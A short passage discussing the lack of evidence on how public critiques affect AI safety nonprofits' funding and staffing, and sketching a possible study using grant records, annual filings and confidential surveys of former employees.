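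No published study appears to measure how critiques have affected AI safety organizations' funding, hiring or behavior. The charity studies are only a rough substitute, because the 42% average fall reflects separate decisions by thousands of donors. An AI safety nonprofit with only one or two funders is likely to lose either a large part of its income or nothing, and it may never learn whether a critique was responsible.

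A basic study would still be possible. Forum posts have dates, some large funders publish their grants, and American nonprofits file annual accounts. A researcher could list every substantial critique over several years, including those that attracted little attention, and compare the criticized organizations' later grants and staff numbers with those of similar organizations that nobody criticized. The researcher could also survey former employees confidentially to find out how many had held back a serious concern, and why. With perhaps a few dozen critiques and so few funders, the study could detect only large effects.
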